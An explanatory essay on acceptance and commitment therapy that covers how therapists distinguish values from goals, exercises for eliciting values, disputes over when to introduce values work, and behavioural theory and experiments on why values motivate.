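# Values and goals in acceptance and commitment therapy and other clinical work, and what the record suggests for eliciting values for AI

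## What do therapists mean by a value, and how does it differ from a goal?

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. The psychologist Steven Hayes began developing it in the 1980s, and in 1999 Hayes, Kirk Strosahl and Kelly Wilson published the manual that set it out in full. Therapists have since used it with anxious patients, people in chronic pain, burnt-out workers and prisoners. *The Valued Living Questionnaire*, by Wilson, Sandoz and colleagues, describes ACT's main aim as helping clients accept the suffering they cannot avoid so that they can act in ways that matter to them. Less distress is welcome but secondary, which is a little unusual for a treatment. An ACT therapist therefore has to find out what matters to the client, and ACT has technical terms for describing it.

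ACT tries to build psychological flexibility, which means staying in contact with the present moment and changing or persisting in what one does according to whether it serves one's values. *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, ACT's professional body, divides this ability into six processes. Acceptance means making room for unpleasant feelings instead of fighting them. Defusion means treating a thought as just a thought, for instance by repeating a painful one aloud until only the sound remains. Being present means attending to what is happening now, without judging it. Self-as-context means seeing oneself as the point of view from which one notices experiences, rather than as the story one tells about oneself. Values are the directions a person chooses. Committed action means setting goals and taking steps that serve those values. On the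 association's account, processes such as acceptance and defusion are means to a life that fits the person's values.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012), in *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning*, borrowed their definition of values for the manual's second edition from a 2009 book by Wilson and Troy DuFrene. Values are "freely chosen, verbally constructed consequences of ongoing, dynamic, evolving patterns of activity", and the main rewards for that activity lie in doing it. Hayes and colleagues admit that this definition is dense, but researchers still use it. *Lessons Learned in Digital Health Promotion* (Criddle, Malvini and colleagues, 2025) describes a health programme for students based on it.

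"Freely chosen" rests on a distinction between choices and decisions. A person bases a decision on reasons, so it can weaken when the reasons change, whereas a person making a choice considers the reasons but does not base the choice on them. The 1999 manual has an exercise to show this, which a reader describes in the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *ACT Book Summary*. The therapist holds out two fists and says "Choose!", and the client points to one. When the therapist asks why, most clients realise that any reason they can offer came after the pointing. Hayes and colleagues concede that no choice is free in a scientific sense. They want the client to feel that the value is their own, which it can be even if they learned it from other people or it concerns other people. Hayes and colleagues say that free choice has nothing to do with individualism.

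"Verbally constructed consequences" are results that a person has put into words, which allows those results to guide behaviour long before they arrive. "Constructed" also implies that people make their values rather than find them. Hayes and colleagues consider the usual term, values clarification, misleading because it suggests that the values already exist and only need making clear. Some ACT writers are less careful to avoid that suggestion. In *ACT Questions and Answers*, the ACT trainer Russ Harris suggests telling a client who cannot name any values that they are "buried down so deep inside you" that the client does not know they are there. This may only be a kind way of talking, but a therapist who is trying to uncover existing values ought to treat a client's first answer rather differently from one who is helping the client form them.

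The phrase about ongoing and evolving patterns marks the difference from goals. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, getting a degree is a discrete goal that a student can reach, while education can continue for a lifetime, whatever certificates the person earns along the way. The pattern may also change as it continues. Criddle and colleagues note that acting on a value affects how the person later understands it.

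The last part of the definition concerns reward. In behavioural psychology, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. The main reinforcer in valued activity is supposed to be intrinsic, meaning that it comes from doing the activity itself. The 1999 manual illustrates this with a skier, in a passage that another instalment of the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *ACT Book Summary* retells. The skier's stated goal is to get down to the lodge. If someone flies the skier there by helicopter, the goal is met, but the skier is furious because they wanted to ski.

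Oddly, the definition still classes values as "consequences". The 1999 manual did the same, calling them "verbally constructed global desired life consequences", as quoted in a third part of the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *ACT Book Summary*. By itself, that phrase could describe a very large and distant goal. Wilson and colleagues call values patterns of activity and, in the next paragraph, a special class of reinforcers. The association's page on the six processes calls them qualities of action. These are three or four different kinds of thing, and writers in this literature switch among them with little comment.

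The last version is the easiest to use in practice. Chase, Houmanfar and colleagues (2013), in *Values are not just goals*, describe values as "adverb-like", a phrase that McLoughlin and Roche (2023) take up in *ACT*, their critique of the therapy. An adverb describes how someone does something. People can teach patiently, argue honestly or look after their bodies carefully, but they never obtain these qualities once and for all, because each time they act they can do so in that way or fail to.

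### West, and the towns on the way

Therapists mostly explain all this to clients with a compass. A traveller can walk west for ever and never arrive at west. There are towns on the road, though, and the traveller can reach each of them, spend the night and cross it off the list. West stands for the value and the towns stand for goals. Psychotherapy Academy's *The Journey of Life* lists "going west" among the traditional ACT interventions, and Counselling Directory's *A GPS system for life* tells the same story with east. (North would spoil it, since a determined traveller does get to the Pole.)

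The same image also shows why ACT uses goals. The website Good Medicine describes a walker on a compass bearing who picks out a tree or hill ahead, steers for it, and on reaching it looks along the bearing for the next one. The walker needs the landmark to have something particular to aim at this afternoon, and the bearing to know where to go next. The walker is also heading west from the first step, long before the first town, and in the same way a person can act on a value today, however far off the goals may be.

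Being a loving partner is an example of a value. Planning a weekend away together is a goal that serves it, and booking the hotel tonight is an action that serves the goal. In ACT, setting the goal and making the booking are both part of committed action.

Suppose the weekend goes ahead. By Sunday night the couple has achieved the goal, but the value is as unfinished as it was on Friday, because they still have to choose how to treat a tired partner at breakfast on Monday. Their next goal might be another trip or something more routine, such as taking over the school run.

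Now suppose the hotel floods and cancels. The goal has failed, but making the booking was still a loving thing to do, and there is an immediate chance to act on the same value by being kind to the disappointed partner. Harris makes the general point that once client and therapist know which values lie under a goal, they can look for ways to live by those values every day, whether or not the client ever achieves the goal. Someone can also achieve the goal without acting on the value, for example if the weekend goes ahead but they spend it sulking over a phone.

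A rough way to sort such statements is to ask whether the aim could ever be finished. If it could, ACT counts it as a goal. This completion test works for the weekend and the loving partner, but some cases are harder to sort.

### What a value is not

People asked about their values very often name a life domain, an area of life in which they might hold values, and most commonly "family". The Valued Living Questionnaire, which Wilson and colleagues developed to measure how far people live by their values, covers ten domains: family, intimate relationships, parenting, friendship, work, education, recreation, spirituality, citizenship and physical self-care. Harris prefers four, which are work, love, play and health, and notes that many of a person's values will be the same in most of them. Knowing the domain helps a therapist see where to look for values, but people can share a domain and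 hold different values within it. Two sisters can both put family first, while one wants to be frank with her relatives and the other wants above all to be gentle with them. McLoughlin and Roche firmly distinguish values, such as kindness and integrity, from other things people say they value, such as family, relationships, money and holidays. ACT's founders have been less strict. Wilson and colleagues use "education" as an example of a value, in contrast to the goal of getting a degree, but also include it in their list of domains.

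People also name feelings as values, such as being happy, confident or less anxious. The 1999 manual treats a value as something a person does, which need not "feel right" at the time. In the manual's example of marriage, feelings of love come and go somewhat unpredictably, so a couple who marry because of them have based their promise on something neither partner controls. If they instead choose to be loving, they can keep doing so when the feeling is absent, whether for an evening or a bad year. The distinction also matters clinically, because a client whose chief aim is to stop feeling anxious is likely to arrange life around avoiding whatever brings the anxiety on, and ACT regards that kind of avoidance as a main source of the trouble.

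Moral rules are harder to separate from values because a rule and a value can have the same wording. A handout from the VA, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, distinguishes values from ethics, morals and codes of conduct, yet McLoughlin and Roche describe ACT values as close to moral characteristics. Both can be right if the difference lies in why the person acts. The association's page on the six processes warns against choices based on thoughts such as "A good person would value Y" or "My mother wants me to value Z". Criddle and colleagues describe someone who goes to the gym for praise. Behaviour analysts call this pliance, meaning behaviour controlled by other people's approval. Criddle and colleagues do not count it as valuing, even if going to the gym is healthy. The therapist's approval can have the same effect on what a client says. The 1999 manual suggests having the client imagine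 that the approval is absent. A therapist might ask a client who says they value learning: what if your parents did not know you had received a Ph.D.?

If nobody else may impose a value, the definition gives a therapist little basis for rejecting an ugly one. A therapist asked Harris about a client who claimed to value success in selling drugs, violence towards anyone who challenged him, and not caring about people who got in his way. Selling drugs successfully is a goal, because it is something to achieve, but being violent and being uncaring are qualities of behaviour. Harris grants that one could call them values if this is truly how the man wants to behave "deep in his heart", but doubts that it is, and advises the therapist to refuse any work that crosses an ethical line. That advice seems right, but the refusal comes from the therapist's ethics rather than from the ACT definition of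 a value.

Clients can also mistake an outcome that depends on other people for a value. "To be respected at work" sounds like a value and has no obvious end point, but it depends on colleagues. The client can only do careful work and deal fairly with people. Toronto Metropolitan University's *The ACT Model* gives the harder example of someone who loves a mentally ill relative. The value lies in caring for the relative, whether or not the relative recovers or is ever grateful. Wilson and colleagues use the example of Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps. In 1945 Frankl had a chance to escape with a colleague. He was running a makeshift clinic with almost no medicine, and on a last round a dying man asked whether Frankl too was getting out. Frankl told the colleague he would stay, and later described a peace unlike any he had felt before. He could not save most of his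 patients, but on Wilson and colleagues' reading, the reward lay in acting as he believed a doctor should.

Few real statements are so easy to label as a value or a goal. The reader who summarised the manual's pages on choice ran an organisation, and he applied the distinction to his own wish that everyone there should be "relatively happy and do a good job". It seemed to him to be a goal, and he could not find the value in it. Under ACT's definition, a value would have to describe how he himself wanted to manage his staff, but his wish described only their happiness and their work.

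## How does a therapist get from a value to a goal in a session?

The manager had a goal but could not find the value behind it. Many clients start in the same position, and therapists have ways of working back from the goal to the value. The 1999 manual describes the opposite order, from values to what the client will do this week, which is easier to follow first.

### From the value to something to do on Tuesday

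The manual supplies three forms, according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's summary of the book. The client writes about their values on one, rates them on another, and lists goals, actions and barriers on the last. Client and therapist then go over the forms together and add to them. Clients often leave a whole life domain blank, and the therapist can then ask what they valued in that domain earlier in life.

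Next the client picks a goal that serves one of the values. Suppose he has written that he wants to be an attentive father. He might choose to eat dinner with his children three times this week, and the actions might be leaving work by half past five on those days and shutting his phone in a drawer. The homework can be a single act or a commitment to repeat one regularly. The manual recommends small, consistent steps over occasional heroic ones.

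Russ Harris's worksheets add a check on how the client words the goal. Many people know the acronym SMART from work, where it usually stands for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Harris (2008), in *Goal Setting Worksheet*, has his own version:

- Specific: the client says what they will do, when and where, and who or what it involves.
- Meaningful: the goal comes from the client's own values, and not from a rigid rule, a wish to please other people or an attempt to avoid pain.
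- Adaptive: as far as the client can predict, reaching the goal will improve their life.
- Realistic: the client has the health, time, money and skills for it.
- Time-bound: the client sets a day and a time, or the nearest they can get.

Harris's version drops "measurable", though a goal with a date and a place is still easy enough to check. The more important change is that the M now refers to values. A salesman's target can be specific, measurable and achievable even if he is chasing it only to impress his father. Under Harris's version, he would go back and think about his values.

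In one slightly awkward example, Harris improves the vague goal "I will be more loving towards my wife" to ringing her at lunchtime to say "I love you". But being loving is a value, and a husband who makes the call and thinks he has finished with being loving has missed the difference between a value and a goal. The worksheet gives some protection against this mistake, because the client writes down the underlying values before any goals. The client then lists the goals in a graded series, from something small enough to do in the next 24 hours to things that may take years.

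The therapist and client then look at obstacles. The manual warns that acting on a value almost always brings up some uncomfortable reaction. The father who leaves at half past five may feel guilty about the work on his desk, or hurt when his children ignore him. The therapist helps him work out what kind of barrier this is and whether he could make room for the feeling and go home anyway. They also look at what makes him unwilling to have the feeling, and whether he stays late to avoid it.

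Practical barriers need different treatment from psychological ones. *Case Formulation Worksheet* (Harris, 2025) has a separate box for external, biological and social barriers. If the father's shift ends at eight, acceptance won't get him home in time for dinner, so he needs a different shift, or he could try breakfast instead.

At the next session the therapist reviews the homework and checks that action, goal and value still connect. The manual compares a life to a path up a mountain, which winds and sometimes dips. A hiker judging by the stretch underfoot will often think things are going badly, while someone across the valley with binoculars can see steady progress. The reader who summarised these pages thought that asking clients every week how far they had moved towards a goal was the kind of snapshot the manual had warned against. That objection is fair, because although a therapist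 can ask the father what he was like at dinner as well as how many dinners he managed, a client inclined to count dinners will probably go on counting them.

### Exercises for finding the value

All this assumes that the client can name a value, but many answer every question about values with "I don't know". Harris says that a few of these clients have not understood the question and need a quick explanation with examples. He thinks that far more often they are trying to avoid an uncomfortable conversation. His simplest remedy is to ask again and have the client think for a minute or two with eyes closed before answering. If that fails, the therapist can use exercises.

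In a card sort, the client puts cards, each naming a value, into piles for very important, quite important and not important. In *Instructions for The Happiness Trap ‘Values, Goals & Barriers’ Cards*, Harris (2014) has the client pick two or three values to focus on for the week. The therapist tells clients who find this impossible that they can change the selection next week. The therapist and client then discuss how to live by those values before setting goals. Recognising a word is easier than coming up with one, so the cards suit people who go blank. But somebody else chose the words, and nearly all of them are flattering. Few people will put honesty on the "not important" pile with a therapist watching, so picking two or three values is probably more informative than the first sort.

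In other exercises, the client imagines what they would like someone to say about them in a birthday speech, or what they would want on their tombstone. Bunting (2010), in *A Valued Path to Change*, describes a version in which the client gives the eulogy they would want at their own funeral. Looking at a whole life is meant to draw the client's attention away from this month's symptoms, since few people want to be remembered for how rarely they felt nervous, and away from what they think they should value. But the client is imagining an audience, and may give an answer such as "everybody admired her", which describes the audience's behaviour. The therapist could then use the manual's technique of removing the approval, described in the last section, and ask whether the client would still want to have lived that way if nobody gave a speech.

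Wilson and Sandoz (2008) give a full script for the "sweet spot" exercise in *Mindfulness, Values, and Therapeutic Relationship in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*. The therapist asks the client to recall a moment when they felt really alive and the struggle that brought them to therapy fell away. The moment can be quite ordinary. With eyes closed, the client notices the sounds in the room and the feel of the chair, then imagines taking a photograph of that moment out of a filing cabinet and pouring their awareness into the person in the picture. After a while, they open their eyes and slowly describe what it was like. The therapist listens without analysing and gently slows the client down if they slip back into a conversational pace. There is often some sadness in the memory, and the therapist makes room for that too.

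Unusually, neither the client nor the therapist has to name the value in this exercise. Wilson and Sandoz recommend it early in treatment because asking "So, what do you value?" in a first session tends to produce explanations and evaluations. That is a sensible reason, but the therapist still needs to know what the value is to help the client reach a goal. A client who remembers fishing with her grandfather may have been moved by his patience, the quiet, or having somebody's full attention. Each suggests something different to do next week, and the therapist will have to ask for some of the explanation the exercise avoided to find out which it was.

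The bull's-eye is a drawing of a dartboard divided into quarters, one for each of Harris's four life domains. In each quarter, the client marks how closely they are living by their values, and a mark in the centre means fully. Researchers also score it as a questionnaire, but in a session it mainly helps people decide where to begin. A client whose mark is near the centre for work but on the rim for health can see that health is the one to talk about. The therapist might ask what would move that mark one ring inwards, and the answer will usually be a goal or an action. Clients need some idea of their values before they can place the marks, because the drawing doesn't identify values for them. Harris advises keeping to one domain in a session and looking for two or three values within it, because more than that gets confusing.

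### When the client brings a goal instead

In practice, therapists often start with a goal and work back to the value. Harris (2017), in *Establishing Behavioural Goals For Therapy*, says that this order is often easier. He gives the example of a housebound woman who wants to take her children to school, and suggests that the value might be loving, caring, connection or responsibility. He is right to leave this as a question, because the goal could serve any of these values and only she can say which.

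Harris has several questions for getting from a goal to a value. The therapist can ask "What's this goal in the service of?" or what the client can learn from the goal about the sort of person they want to be. The therapist can also ask how the client wants to treat people while pursuing it. Asking what a goal is for may only turn up another goal. For example, the client may want a promotion for the money, and the money for a house. The therapist then has to keep asking until an answer describes a way of acting. Asking how the client wants to behave while pursuing the goal leads to a value faster, but that value may have little to do with why they wanted the goal.

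In this invented dialogue, Dana tells her therapist, "I want a promotion. That's my main value, getting on." The therapist asks, "What would achieving that let you do or be?" "I'd earn more," Dana says. "And I'd be in charge of the new starters. Nobody looks after them. I spent my whole first year terrified." The therapist asks, "If you were in charge of them, how would you want to treat them?" "I'd be patient. I'd want them to feel they could ask me anything." "And what if somebody else gets the job?" "I'd be livid," says Dana. "But I suppose the new starters would still be there." The therapist asks what being patient with them could look like this week. Dana decides to take the newest one for coffee on Thursday at eleven and go through whatever he is stuck on. She says she is still applying for the promotion, and the therapist says that she should.

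Dana's first answer, more money, was another goal. She also wanted new starters to feel able to ask her anything, but that is partly up to them. Being patient is up to her, and she can do it on Thursday whoever gets the promotion. The value a client reaches also depends partly on which of their answers the therapist follows up. Dana mentioned money and new starters together, and the therapist asked about the new starters. A different therapist might have asked about the money and learned that Dana supports her mother. They would then have ended up with a different value and plan, though neither value would be false.

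Many clients come to therapy with goals about feelings, such as being less anxious or no longer depressed, and these need a different approach. Harris calls them emotional goals, and he also wants behavioural goals, meaning things the client wants to do. To get from one to the other, he asks the client to imagine that a magic wand has stripped their difficult thoughts and feelings of all power over them. He then asks what they would start or stop doing, how they would treat people, and whom they would stop avoiding. Someone who replies "I'd go to my sister's parties" has named something they could do while still anxious, and much of ACT consists of helping them do it.

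When clients insist that their behaviour is fine and only the feeling is wrong, Harris asks who would notice if the feeling went away, and what those people would see. If that doesn't produce a goal either, he settles for learning new skills to handle difficult feelings, which he counts as behavioural because learning is something a person does. This is slightly too convenient, because a client who came in wanting to feel calm may well agree to "handle feelings better" and take it to mean feeling calm. Harris does tell therapists to confirm the aim out loud, and he expects some clients to protest that they want to get rid of the feelings altogether. As homework, those clients list everything they have tried to get rid of the feelings and how long the relief lasted. The list prepares them for what ACT calls creative hopelessness, in which clients face the fact that their efforts to control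 their feelings have not worked.

ACT therapists also watch for "dead person's goals", which a corpse could meet better than the client. "I'll never argue with my husband" and "be less anxious" are examples, since a dead person neither argues nor feels anxious. Harris accepts such goals as a starting point and then asks, "What will you do instead?" The wife might decide to tell her husband when she is annoyed and to let him finish his sentences, which gives her something to do when an argument would otherwise begin. If a client becomes hostile or shuts down, Harris tells therapists to stop pushing and to accept, for now, a vague agreement to work on building a better life.

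### Early or late?

Therapists disagree about when in a course of treatment to do this. In the 1999 manual, clients turn to values and commitment late, after they have looked at how their attempts to control their feelings have failed and have learned defusion and related skills. Bunting explains that ACT's founders worried that clients without those skills would offer values that were really rules they felt obliged to follow, attempts to please someone, or ways of avoiding pain. Many therapists start with values anyway, because they think clients need a reason to do the hard parts. Harris similarly argues for setting behavioural goals at the start, because clients may be more willing to practise acceptance if it will help them do something they want to do.

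Kelly Wilson, who co-wrote the manual, does not treat its order as binding. In a passage from a later book, published by the training company Praxis as *Using Mindfulness to Settle into Change*, he calls the order "an entirely open empirical question". He usually begins with a gentle assessment of values, unless the client is too distressed to talk about direction at all. He also warns that values and vulnerabilities come together. A man who starts to talk about being a good parent will soon think of all the ways he has failed as one. If therapists assume they have finished with avoidance before they reach values, the client can become very clear about their values and then do none of the homework. Wilson's solution is to move back and forth, returning to acceptance and mindfulness whenever the client gets stuck. Psychotherapy Academy's *Sequencing ACT Interventions for PTSD* likewise teaches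 that no single order suits every client.

Researchers have not settled on when to introduce values either. The therapists in *Cognitive Mediators of Treatment for Social Anxiety Disorder* (2014) left values clarification until sessions 6 to 11 of 12. In *A workplace Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) intervention* (2022), healthcare staff did a card sort in the first of four sessions. The liver transplant patients in *Effect of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy on Motivation and Adherence* (2025) worked on values right after the introduction, before defusion or acceptance.

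Two small studies are more directly relevant. Bunting, a doctoral student of Steven Hayes, tested early values work at a university counselling centre. Thirty-three students had a values session of 30 to 45 minutes along with their intake interview, and 35 had the interview alone. The session included questions such as which activities the student's symptoms interfered with, but no acceptance or defusion work. Most students then went on to whatever therapy the centre offered.

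Three months later, the average score on the Beck Depression Inventory, where higher means more depressed, had dropped from 20.0 to 11.5 in the group with the ordinary interview and from 17.8 to 15.0 in the values group. The difference between those drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Among students who were at least mildly depressed at the start, the difference was larger and significant, but those with the ordinary interview had started about seven points higher, so they had more room to improve. Bunting had also assigned students by appointment schedule, not at random. The two groups did not differ on general health or on the measures of values and purpose.

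These results are weak evidence that the session did harm and no evidence that it helped, and a student of ACT's founder is unlikely to have wanted them. Bunting suggests that the session may have raised expectations that the later therapy did not meet, so that students blamed themselves. Another possibility is that the later therapy contradicted the session. The centre was sending as many clients as it could to groups, most of them titled "Take Control of Your Life", while an ACT therapist would have been teaching the same students to stop trying to control their feelings. If so, the problem was the handover to a different kind of therapy, not starting with values.

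In the second study, *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Modules*, Villatte, Vilardaga and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 distressed adults to eight sessions on either values and committed action or acceptance and defusion. Both groups improved, the values group more in quality of life and the acceptance group more in symptoms. Two people in the values group did not benefit and became less accepting of their thoughts and feelings. They were the only two in that group with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whereas two people with PTSD in the acceptance group improved along with everyone else. Villatte and colleagues suggest that people with PTSD may need acceptance work first, and they cite an earlier client who could not tolerate values work until after six sessions of acceptance work.

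This evidence comes from four people and a case report, and neither study gave clients the same treatment in two different orders, which would be needed to settle the dispute. For now, Wilson's habit looks reasonable. These studies give little reason not to open with values if the therapist can switch to acceptance when the client gets stuck. A values session on its own, before someone else's treatment, looks less promising.

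### Do the exercises find out what people value?

McLoughlin and Roche raise a more basic objection. They accept that adding a values component to an intervention can help, but studies of this do not show which exercise a therapist should use, or whether any of the exercises makes clients clearer about their values. They say that, with a few exceptions, researchers have not tested whether the card sort, the sweet spot, the birthday speech or the tombstone does this. Companies sell card sorts to therapists, and researchers also use them as measures. McLoughlin and Roche argue that it is not enough for clients and therapists to like an exercise and feel that it worked, because clients get better for many other reasons. Wilson and Sandoz had themselves offered the sweet spot as a suggestion for therapists and called for basic research on the processes behind it.

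McLoughlin and Roche also think the exercises could do harm, though they label this part of their argument conjecture. A client might name values that they only wish they held, or that other people have pressed on them, and then arrange their life around those. A client might also name the right value and feel worse, because any ideal is also a standard that a person can fail to meet. In earlier research that McLoughlin and Roche cite, positive statements about oneself lowered the mood of people with low self-esteem, and a well-chosen value might do the same to someone who feels far from living up to it. Bunting similarly guessed, after seeing the depressed students' results, that the session had raised the students' standards for themselves and that they had blamed themselves.

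The worry about wrong answers depends on what one thinks a value is. McLoughlin and Roche speak of discovering values, and they argue that values are not infinitely malleable because they partly reflect personality, which is partly inherited. On that view, a client can be mistaken about their values. If people construct their values, as Hayes and colleagues hold, a sincere answer cannot be inaccurate in quite the same way. One could still check whether the client gives a similar answer next month, whether they would give it to somebody other than the therapist, and whether it affects what they do.

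McLoughlin and Roche propose testing the exercises in two steps, first for whether they improve value clarity and then for their effects on valued action and well-being. Trials of whole programmes cannot isolate the effects of the exercises. The transplant patients had eight weekly three-hour sessions on everything from values to defusion, and any part of the programme could have caused a difference between them and the control group. A useful test would also have to look at who benefits. The therapists who ran Bunting's values session all thought that it had helped some students and not others, and that some students could not get in touch with their values in the time available. There were too few students to tell how those it helped differed from the rest.

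## Why does behavioural theory treat values as never finished?

A therapist who helps a client put a value into words hopes the words will change what the client does, perhaps for years. That effect needs explaining in behaviour analysis, the tradition ACT comes from, because behaviour analysts explain what people do by what has already happened to them. B. F. Skinner held that people repeat acts that have brought them reinforcers, and he treated values in the same way. Ruiz and Roche (2007), in *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis*, quote his remark that "any list of values is a list of reinforcers". By that definition, a pigeon that pecks a key for grain would also have values. Plumb, Stewart and colleagues (2009), in *In search of meaning*, complain that Skinner never specified whether or how human values differ from those of other animals.

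### Consequences that have not happened yet

A reinforcer affects later behaviour because it has already followed earlier behaviour, so grain that will arrive next year can't affect a pigeon's pecking today. Many things people care about are years away, and some have never happened to anyone. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) gives the example of world peace. People march for it, even though it can't have reinforced anyone's marching because it has never happened.

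Skinner translated statements about purpose into statements about the past. Someone who says "I am looking for my glasses" means, roughly, that behaving like this has turned up the glasses before, and that they will stop when they find them. This works for glasses, but the marcher has no past experience of marching bringing about peace. Many psychologists would say instead that a mental picture of peace guides the marching. Ramnerö and Törneke object that a representation must represent something, and the future doesn't exist yet. This objection is not fully convincing, since people can draw unicorns, which don't exist either. Their practical objection is stronger. A therapist can't directly change a client's mental picture, but the two of them can change what they say to each other.

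They therefore look for the cause in the words a person hears, says or thinks before acting. Skinner had already described rule-governed behaviour, in which someone acts on a statement of what to do and what will result. A man who hears that his glasses are in the mashed potatoes may dig around in the pot, although he has never found glasses in potatoes before. Skinner did not explain how a sentence could have this effect.

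### How words change what is rewarding

Relational frame theory, which Steven Hayes and other researchers developed alongside ACT, is an attempt to fill that gap. According to the theory, people learn in childhood to use cues, usually words, to respond to one thing in terms of another, regardless of what the two things look like. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Health Behavior Change* illustrates this with a cigarette. The word "is" in "this is a cigarette" leads the listener to treat the sound "cigarette" and the object as the same. If the listener then hears that a certain brand contains poison, they may be afraid to touch a cigarette of that brand, though no cigarette has ever poisoned them.

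Each way of relating things is a frame. There are frames for sameness, opposition, comparison, time, cause and point of view, and one for hierarchy, in which one thing belongs to another or is part of it. People can also combine the relations they have learned. If A is more than B, and B is more than C, they can work out that A is more than C without anyone telling them. In the same way, someone can think that acting now will lead to a later result, and that the result will be better than what they have. They feel whatever hope or dread that thought brings while the result is still in the future.

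In augmenting, a verbal statement changes how rewarding or punishing something is. In Ramnerö and Törneke's example, a person who likes Scotch hears that Japanese whisky is better and may now want it without having tasted it. Hierarchical framing means treating an act as an instance or part of something larger. In ACT's account, values require both processes, because a value has to make some actions more rewarding and the person has to see which actions belong to it.

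People can learn the verbal links. In *Using Equivalence-Based Instruction to Teach Value-Congruent Action Identification to Autistic Teens*, Chastain and Dixon (2026) taught three teenagers to say which outcomes followed from certain actions, and then which of their own values those outcomes went with. Two could then go straight from a value to an action without being taught that link. The third managed some of these links after extra training. But the teenagers only had to name the actions, so the study gives little evidence about whether they would do them.

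Engle (2017), in *A Comparison of ACT Values Procedures to Increase Valued Behaviors*, measured an action, giving to charity, in an experiment with 236 online workers. Two values groups wrote about a topic of concern and responded to statements such as "It is important to take care of people who are less fortunate", while a control group wrote about time management. All participants could later give some of their pay to charity, and both values groups were more likely than the control group to give something (p = .008 and p = .01). One values group had also rated how well their recent behaviour matched their values, but this made no further difference. Augmenting would explain these results, but so would embarrassment at keeping all the money after agreeing that it is important to take care of the less fortunate.

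### A dull hour of physiotherapy

Suppose Martin has had a knee replacement and has to do an hour of boring, painful exercises every day. If he stops, the pain eases at once, which reinforces stopping, while the benefit of carrying on is months away. Judging by the immediate consequences, he will probably give up within a fortnight.

Martin has also told his therapist that he wants to be an active grandfather who joins in. He could connect this to the exercises with a frame of cause, such as "If I do these, I can play football with Ella in the spring." That is already augmenting, because twenty knee bends now feel like progress towards something he wants. But the reward depends on him being able to play in the spring. If the surgeon tells him that the knee will never be up to football, he loses his reason to do the bends.

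With a hierarchical frame he would think, "Doing these exercises is part of being a grandfather who joins in." The first bend on the first morning would then count as part of being that grandfather, and so would ringing Ella afterwards to hear about school. After bad news from the surgeon he might sensibly drop some of the exercises, but he could still join in another way that afternoon.

In the manual's skiing image, a helicopter takes a keen skier straight to the lodge and spoils the day. Martin, however, would stop his exercises at once if somebody could give him a working knee without them. So the exercises are not rewarding in the way that skiing is. Any reward they have comes from being an active grandfather, and it will last only while he keeps seeing them as part of that. ACT's definition allows for this, since it places the reward in the whole pattern of activity and does not require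 every part to be enjoyable. But a therapist who tells Martin to value the process needs to make clear whether that means the exercises or being an active grandfather.

Hierarchical framing can also connect an act to a goal. Ramnerö and Törneke describe treatment for anxiety in which the patient gradually faces what they fear. The aim, which Ramnerö and Törneke call a treatment goal, is to live more independently. The patient can see each small step as part of that goal and find it rewarding, even while anxiety still controls most of their life. Because the same mechanism can connect an act to a value, relational frame theory doesn't by itself separate goals from values.

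### Does the reward run out?

The 1999 manual bases the difference between values and goals on motivation. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's summary of these pages, needing to reach goals gives people motivation and direction but also keeps them in a constant state of deprivation. The summary notes that the word "want" originally meant "missing". Once a person has what they wanted, it is no longer missing and stops motivating them. Skinner's searcher likewise stops looking after finding the glasses. A value has no such stopping point, and if the reward comes from the action itself, the person gets it each time they act.

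Because a value has no end point, Martin can't finish being an active grandfather by playing one game of football, but it doesn't follow that he will go on finding it rewarding. Even a keen skier may have had enough by the sixth run, and adults tire of hide-and-seek well before a four-year-old does. The lack of an end point comes from how the value is worded, and finding out whether the activity stays rewarding requires observing the person. The manual's gardening metaphor partly supports this, since gardeners would not need to be told to stick with the plot they chose and see what happens, without deciding that the grass is greener elsewhere, if gardening were always rewarding.

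Goals are also better motivators than the argument implies. A person who reaches one can set another, and Ramnerö and Törneke report that harder goals improve performance whether or not people reach them. They favour the explanation that someone who has done three tasks out of ten sees that they are closer to ten than when they started, and finds this rewarding. This kind of feedback is harder to give on an open-ended value. Martin's physiotherapist can tell him that he has done twelve bends out of twenty, but nobody can measure how far he has come towards being an active grandfather. This seems a good reason to have both values and goals, as ACT does.

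In the manual's image of the mountain path, the observer with the binoculars is judging the hiker's progress towards the top, so the image doesn't really favour process over outcome either. It is sensible advice against checking one's progress too often, and it would suit someone saving for a house just as well as someone trying to be kind.

Behaviour analysts also disagree about the word "intrinsic". Ramnerö and Törneke note that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcers has drawn severe criticism, and they doubt that the matching distinction between goals means much in behavioural terms. Ella's laughter, for example, will be much of what keeps Martin joining in, and it isn't obvious whether it is part of the activity or a consequence of it.

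### The cold-water experiments

Sierra, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Common Physical Properties and Augmental Functions in Metaphor Effect*, tested whether words about something important help people put up with pain. They had undergraduates in Colombia hold a hand in water at about 5°C for as long as they could, then listen to a four-minute recording and try again. In the recording, the student stands at the edge of a swamp that takes five minutes to swim across. For half the students, the far side holds the most important thing in their life, and for the rest it looks the same as the near side. The swamp is also either very cold, like the water in the experiment, or filthy.

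Sierra and colleagues randomly assigned 80 students to the four versions. To deal with extreme scores, they dropped the two highest and two lowest in each group of 20, which left 64 students. These are the average times on the second attempt, as a percentage of the first:

| | Most important thing on the far side | Same landscape on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Cold swamp | 203% | 172% |
| Filthy swamp | 172% | 139% |

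Putting something important on the far side of the swamp raised pain tolerance by about 32 percentage points on average (p = .017), and making the swamp cold had a similar effect. The students' ratings of the pain did not change significantly, so they seem to have put up with the pain longer without feeling it less, as an ACT therapist would hope.

The script is a rather odd test of values, though. It describes "this thing you dream about" waiting on the other side, and a comprehension question afterwards asked what the student would obtain by swimming across. Something to reach and have is closer to a goal than to a value in ACT's sense. The swimmer would gladly skip the swim if offered a lift like the one from the skier's helicopter. At best the experiment shows augmenting, and it doesn't test whether a reward found in the acting itself lasts longer.

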